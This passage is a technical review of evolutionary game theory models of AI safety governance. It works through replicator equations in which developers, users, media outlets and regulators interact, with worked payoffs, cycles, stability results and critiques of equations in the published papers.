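In the models described so far, only developers change their strategies, while the market pays a fixed amount and the authorities detect unsafe work at a fixed rate. In reality, customers may abandon a company with a bad safety record, and a regulator may stop inspecting an industry that looks safe. Since 2024, several papers, most of them co-written by Han, have modelled users, regulators or the media alongside developers.

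### One equation for each population

Users imitate other users and developers imitate other developers, so each population has its own replicator equation. As in the single-population model, a type's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over its own population's average. But a developer's payoff now depends on the mix of users it serves, and a user's payoff depends on the mix of developers.

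If a population has two types and x is the share of the first, its equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff of the first type − payoff of the second).

In the standard version, the payoff gap between safe and unsafe developers depends only on the other populations. Developers do not affect each other's payoffs, which is a large departure from the race model.

### Users who check and users who trust

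*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers and users without a government. In each round, one user meets one developer and decides whether to adopt its product. The user can pay for a news outlet that investigates developers and identifies them correctly 90% of the time.

Suppose first that there are only two types of users. Trusting users adopt every product, and checking users follow the outlet's advice. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.05 for the outlet. A developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product and pays 0.2 for safety. The average payoffs are then as follows. (Worked figures in this section are calculations from the published payoffs, unless a source is named.)

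| | Checking user | Trusting user |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | Developer 0.16, user 0.31 | Developer 0.20, user 0.40 |
| Unsafe developer | Developer 0.04, user −0.13 | Developer 0.40, user −0.80 |

Let y be the share of developers who are safe and z the share of users who check. Subtracting payoffs gives

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(0.32z − 0.2)

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(0.67 − 0.76y).

Both populations are at rest when 62.5% of users check and about 88% of developers are safe. Each population's payoffs determine the other's mix. If the cost of safety rose from 0.2 to 0.25, the share of users who check would rise to 78%, but the share of safe developers would not change. Making the outlet free for users would instead raise the share of safe developers to about 95%.

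Away from the rest point, each population keeps changing in response to the other. When many developers are unsafe, users who check do better than those who trust, so checking spreads. Once more than 62.5% of users check, safe developers do better than unsafe ones, and safety spreads too. When more than 88% of developers are safe, users save money by trusting, so checking declines. Once the share of users who check falls below 62.5%, unsafe developers spread again.

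To see that this goes on forever, consider the product

y^0.67 × (1 − y)^0.09 × z^0.20 × (1 − z)^0.12.

Differentiating the product and substituting the two equations shows that it stays constant over time. The product is largest at the rest point and falls in every direction away from it, so the states that share any smaller value form a closed loop around that point. If half of developers start out safe and half of users start out checking, the population follows a loop on which the safe share swings between about 49% and 99.7%. Over a full loop, the share of safe developers averages 88% and the share of users who check averages 62.5%, the same as at the rest point.

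### Why the mixture does not attract

A rest point is asymptotically stable if populations that start close to it stay close and eventually reach it. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (Bauer, Broom and Alonso, 2019) restates a general result about the standard equations for several populations, in which members of the same population do not affect each other's payoffs. A state is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, so every population must consist of a single type that earns more than any alternative would. A mixture cannot meet this condition, because types that coexist at rest earn the same.

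With two types in each population, if the safe share rises slightly above its rest value, the payoff gap between safe and unsafe developers stays at zero, so nothing pulls the share back directly. Any correction must come through the users, and it arrives late. The eigenvalues that describe small disturbances add up to zero, so they can't all have negative real parts, as a return to rest would require. The Fermi rule changes how fast the shares move but not this conclusion.

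The proof for any number of types shows that, after a suitable change in the speed of movement, the equations preserve the volume of a set of starting states as it moves. The set therefore cannot shrink to a point inside the state space. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) credits this argument to Ritzberger and Weibull in 1995.

The result is consistent with the stable mixture in the late race, because developers compete with each other there but not in the user model. Adding competition with the late race's payoffs and detection to the user model would make the swings die down, because safety becomes less attractive as it spreads. Adding competition from the early race at p_r = 0.6 would make the swings grow, because safety becomes more attractive as it spreads. An unsafe developer's lead over its safe rivals shrinks from 30 per round when nobody is safe to 10 when nearly everyone is.

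Exploration can also turn the loops into an inward spiral. Bauer and colleagues add a term that pulls each population towards a fixed mix of types, and show that this can stabilise mixtures that the populations would not otherwise settle into. In the example, if developers and users each explore at a rate of 0.001 per unit of time, a small disturbance halves about every three and a half loops.

### When users can refuse

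The full media model adds users who never adopt AI and users who follow a free outlet whose advice is no better than a coin toss. The only strict equilibrium is now the worst outcome, in which every developer is unsafe and nobody adopts. When all developers are safe and all users trust them, a developer that becomes unsafe saves the cost of safety and loses no customers, so this state is not an equilibrium. Safe development can therefore persist only through the cycle between checking and trusting.

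The outcome depends on how many developers are safe at the start. With the payoffs above and all four user types equally common, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find lasting cycles if 50% of developers are safe at first, but a collapse if 45% are. Users do better by paying for the outlet than by refusing AI only if more than about 30% of developers are safe. If the safe share starts at 45%, it falls below this level before enough users have started checking.

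With the costs of safety and of the outlet both set at 0.1, 38.6% of over a million starting mixes ended in collapse. But in simulations with 100 users, 50 developers and some exploration, populations regularly escaped the collapsed state because a few users and developers kept trying other strategies.

The outcome also depends on how fast each group adapts. If users switched strategies twice as fast as developers, the population that started at 45% safe would recover. Faster adaptation does not always help, though. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models banks that use algorithms to assess loan applicants, who can improve their finances or fake their data. In this model, retraining the algorithms faster can lead to a state where faking prevails. If strict banks explain to rejected applicants how to qualify, some populations cycle. Lenient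 banks attract fakers, banks become stricter, applicants improve, and banks relax again.

#### An extra factor in the media equations

The media paper prints its replicator equations with both corrections at once. It subtracts the average payoff and also multiplies by one minus the type's share:

dx_i/dt = x_i(1 − x_i)(π_i − π̄).

The factor 1 − x_i should multiply the payoff gap between two types, and the average payoff should appear only in an equation without that factor. If all four user types followed the printed equation, the total of their shares would change at a rate of −Σ x_i²(π_i − π̄), which is generally not zero, so the shares would stop adding up to one.

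The paper sets the share of trusting users to one minus the shares of the other three types, which keeps the total at one but puts the whole error into the trusting share. Suppose half of developers are safe, 80% of users pay for the good outlet and 20% follow the free one. The share of trusting users would then grow from zero at a rate of 1.8 percentage points per unit of time, although there are no trusting users to copy and trusting would have the lowest payoff. If the 80% and 20% were swapped, the share would fall below zero. Developers have only two types, so for them the extra factor changes the speed but keeps the total at one.

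The main finding holds under the standard equation, which also gives recovery from 50% safe and collapse from 45%. But one of the limits looks doubtful. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues report cooperation for outlet costs up to about 0.35, whereas under the standard equation checking dies out once the outlet costs more than about 0.21. Above that price, either trusting or refusing has a higher payoff than checking at every level of safety. Even if unsafe products did unlimited harm, the limit would be only 0.32. The extra factor might explain the difference, as might averaging over the early part of each run, before checking has died out.

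### Regulators with their own interests

In the earlier model, the institution that punished broken commitments always did its job. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Trust AI Regulation?*. In their model, users choose whether to adopt AI, developers whether to be safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. The regulators could be, for example, private auditors who save money by cutting corners.

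Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of safe developers and z the share of effective regulators. Safety costs a developer c_P, and an effective regulator imposes a penalty u on an unsafe developer whose product a user has adopted. A safe developer's payoff advantage is then

uxz − c_P.

Effective regulation costs c_R, and punishing a developer costs a further v. An effective regulator's advantage over an ineffective one is

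−c_R − vx(1 − y),

which is always negative. Regulators therefore stop enforcing the rules, developers become unsafe, and users adopt AI only if even an unsafe product benefits them. There is no cycle or lasting mixture, and heavier penalties do not help because nobody imposes them.

One remedy is for the government to pay regulators a bonus for each unsafe developer they catch. Their advantage becomes

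−c_R + x(1 − y)(bonus − v).

This can be positive, but only while some developers are unsafe. If every developer complied, regulators would earn no bonuses and would go back to cutting corners. When all users adopt, the rest point has a share c_R/(bonus − v) of developers who are unsafe and a share c_P/u of regulators who are effective. The two shares then circle this point, as the shares of developers and users do in the media model.

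For example, if the bonus minus the cost of punishing is four times the cost of regulating, 25% of developers are unsafe on average. Users still benefit on average from adopting AI if an unsafe product harms them less than three times as much as a safe one helps them. Doubling the penalty for developers would halve the share of effective regulators but would not change the share of safe developers.

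In the other remedy, users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. Regulators receive funding b_R only when users adopt, so an ineffective regulator now loses that funding. The state in which users adopt, developers are safe and regulators are effective becomes a strict equilibrium if b_R > c_R and u > c_P. Populations near this state move towards it without any bonus. This is the best result among the models in which regulators may cut corners.

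This result, however, depends on users learning the regulator's reputation at no cost. Alalawi and colleagues leave out users who adopt AI regardless of that reputation. If learning it had a cost, then whenever all regulators were effective, these users would do slightly better than users who check, and they would spread. Regulators could then cut corners without losing funding, much as unsafe developers return in the media model once users stop checking.

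### Users who monitor over many rounds

*Trust or Check?* treats trust as a decision to monitor less often. A user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and the developer is either safe or unsafe throughout. Some users always adopt and others never do. A third type adopts at first, checks every round and stops adopting when the developer is unsafe. Two other types start the same way but later check only a quarter of the time, one after the developer has been safe for three rounds and the other after it has been unsafe for three.

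Three simple outcomes can be stable:

- Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts, which is stable if unsafe AI harms users.
- Developers are unsafe and everyone adopts, which is stable if even unsafe AI benefits users and the penalty is below the cost of safety.
- Developers are safe and everyone adopts, which is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

The paper's main simulations use a penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, so only the first outcome is stable. Users gain 4 from safe AI and lose 0.8 from unsafe AI. When all strategies start out equally common, developers quickly become safe if the cost of monitoring is low. If that cost is 0.5 per round, safety rises and falls in cycles. If it is 1, developers end up unsafe and users stop adopting AI.

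A small share of monitoring users can keep developers safe. An unsafe developer sells to a monitoring user in only one round out of ten, so developers earn more by being safe as long as more than about 11% of users monitor and the rest always adopt. But if monitoring has any cost, users who never check earn slightly more when all developers are safe. Monitoring then declines, so even near-complete safety cannot last indefinitely in these equations.

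The paper links the cycles to a mixture of users who always adopt and users who never do. That mixture exists only if the penalty is at least as large as the cost of safety, and here the penalty is smaller. A better candidate is a rest point where 89% of users always adopt, 11% are of the type that stops checking unsafe developers, and 49% of developers are safe. The paper rules this point out, but its formula puts the point among the possible states when unsafe AI harms users.

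At the matching rest point, 87% of developers are safe if monitoring costs 0.1, but only 20% are if it costs 1. Users do better by refusing AI than by always adopting it once the safe share falls below 17%, so at the higher monitoring cost a drop of about three percentage points is enough to drive them away.

Learning from experience makes safety more robust. With Q-learning, most developers stay safe at a monitoring cost of 1. At a cost of 2, they become unsafe if learners explore 1% of the time, but 56% remain safe if learners explore 10%. Exploration keeps a few users monitoring even when monitoring isn't worth its cost.

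### When good behaviour reinforces itself

In *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find no cycles in their model of a government, AI firms and users. Firms produce true or false information, users adopt or ignore it, and the government chooses whether to regulate.

Each party's good behaviour encourages the others or leaves them unaffected. Truthful firms gain when users adopt, users gain when firms are truthful, and the government gains when users adopt true information under regulation. Above all, the government gains just as much from regulating when no firm is lying, so it has no reason to relax. Li and colleagues at one point call the interior rest point asymptotically stable, but their own eigenvalue calculation rules this out.

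The good outcome is stable under three conditions:

- The firm's reward for truth, its penalty for falsehood, its sales and its potential loss of reputation together exceed the cost of producing true information.
- The value of true information to users, plus what they would lose by ignoring it, exceeds the cost of adopting it.
- The government's gains from regulating, plus what it would lose by not regulating, exceed the cost of regulation.

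Li and colleagues ran simulations from 64 starting points, with the reward and penalty adding up to 2, 4, 11 or 22, against a cost of 10 for producing true information. When the total was 2 or 4, every run ended with false information, no adoption and a government that kept regulating. When it was 11 or 22, every run ended well.

None of these four levels falls in the range where the outcome depends on the starting point. If the reward and penalty add up to between 4 and 10, the good and bad outcomes are both stable. At 7, for instance, firms do better by being truthful when the government regulates and more than half of users adopt, and users do better by adopting when more than half of firms are truthful. This is a Stag Hunt between two populations, so a temporary subsidy could have a lasting effect.

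The model's optimistic results depend on the odd assumption that a firm earns nothing and loses reputation when users adopt its false information. In the race model and the other models in this section, developers are tempted to cut corners because unsafe products sell.

### Social context without a race

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, which Han co-wrote, criticizes existing models of AI development for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, although open and commercial systems may coexist and companies may share safety tests or profits. It also criticizes them for neglecting the social context, such as whether users trust AI enough to adopt it. It raises the questions of when users' decisions would slow a risky race or speed it up, and how public scandals would change developers' incentives.

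The models with users and regulators address part of this. They have no single winner, and they show how customers can make safety profitable. They also include harm to users, which the race game leaves out, although Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits harm to the rest of society.

But these models achieve this by leaving out the race between developers. No developer gains speed by being unsafe, takes a prize from a rival or falls behind, so the models cannot show whether users would slow a race. They also leave out scandals that damage trust in the whole industry, since the media outlet judges each developer separately.

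The race game gives a rough idea of what users could do, because a customer switching from an unsafe developer to a safe rival has the same effect as detection. Detection hardly affects payoffs in the early race, so users could do little there unless they could also deny an unsafe developer the prize. In the late race at p_r = 0.35, customers abandoning unsafe developers in about 36% of rounds would be enough. Leaving out the social context therefore matters most where companies depend on current sales, and much less in a short race for an enormous prize.
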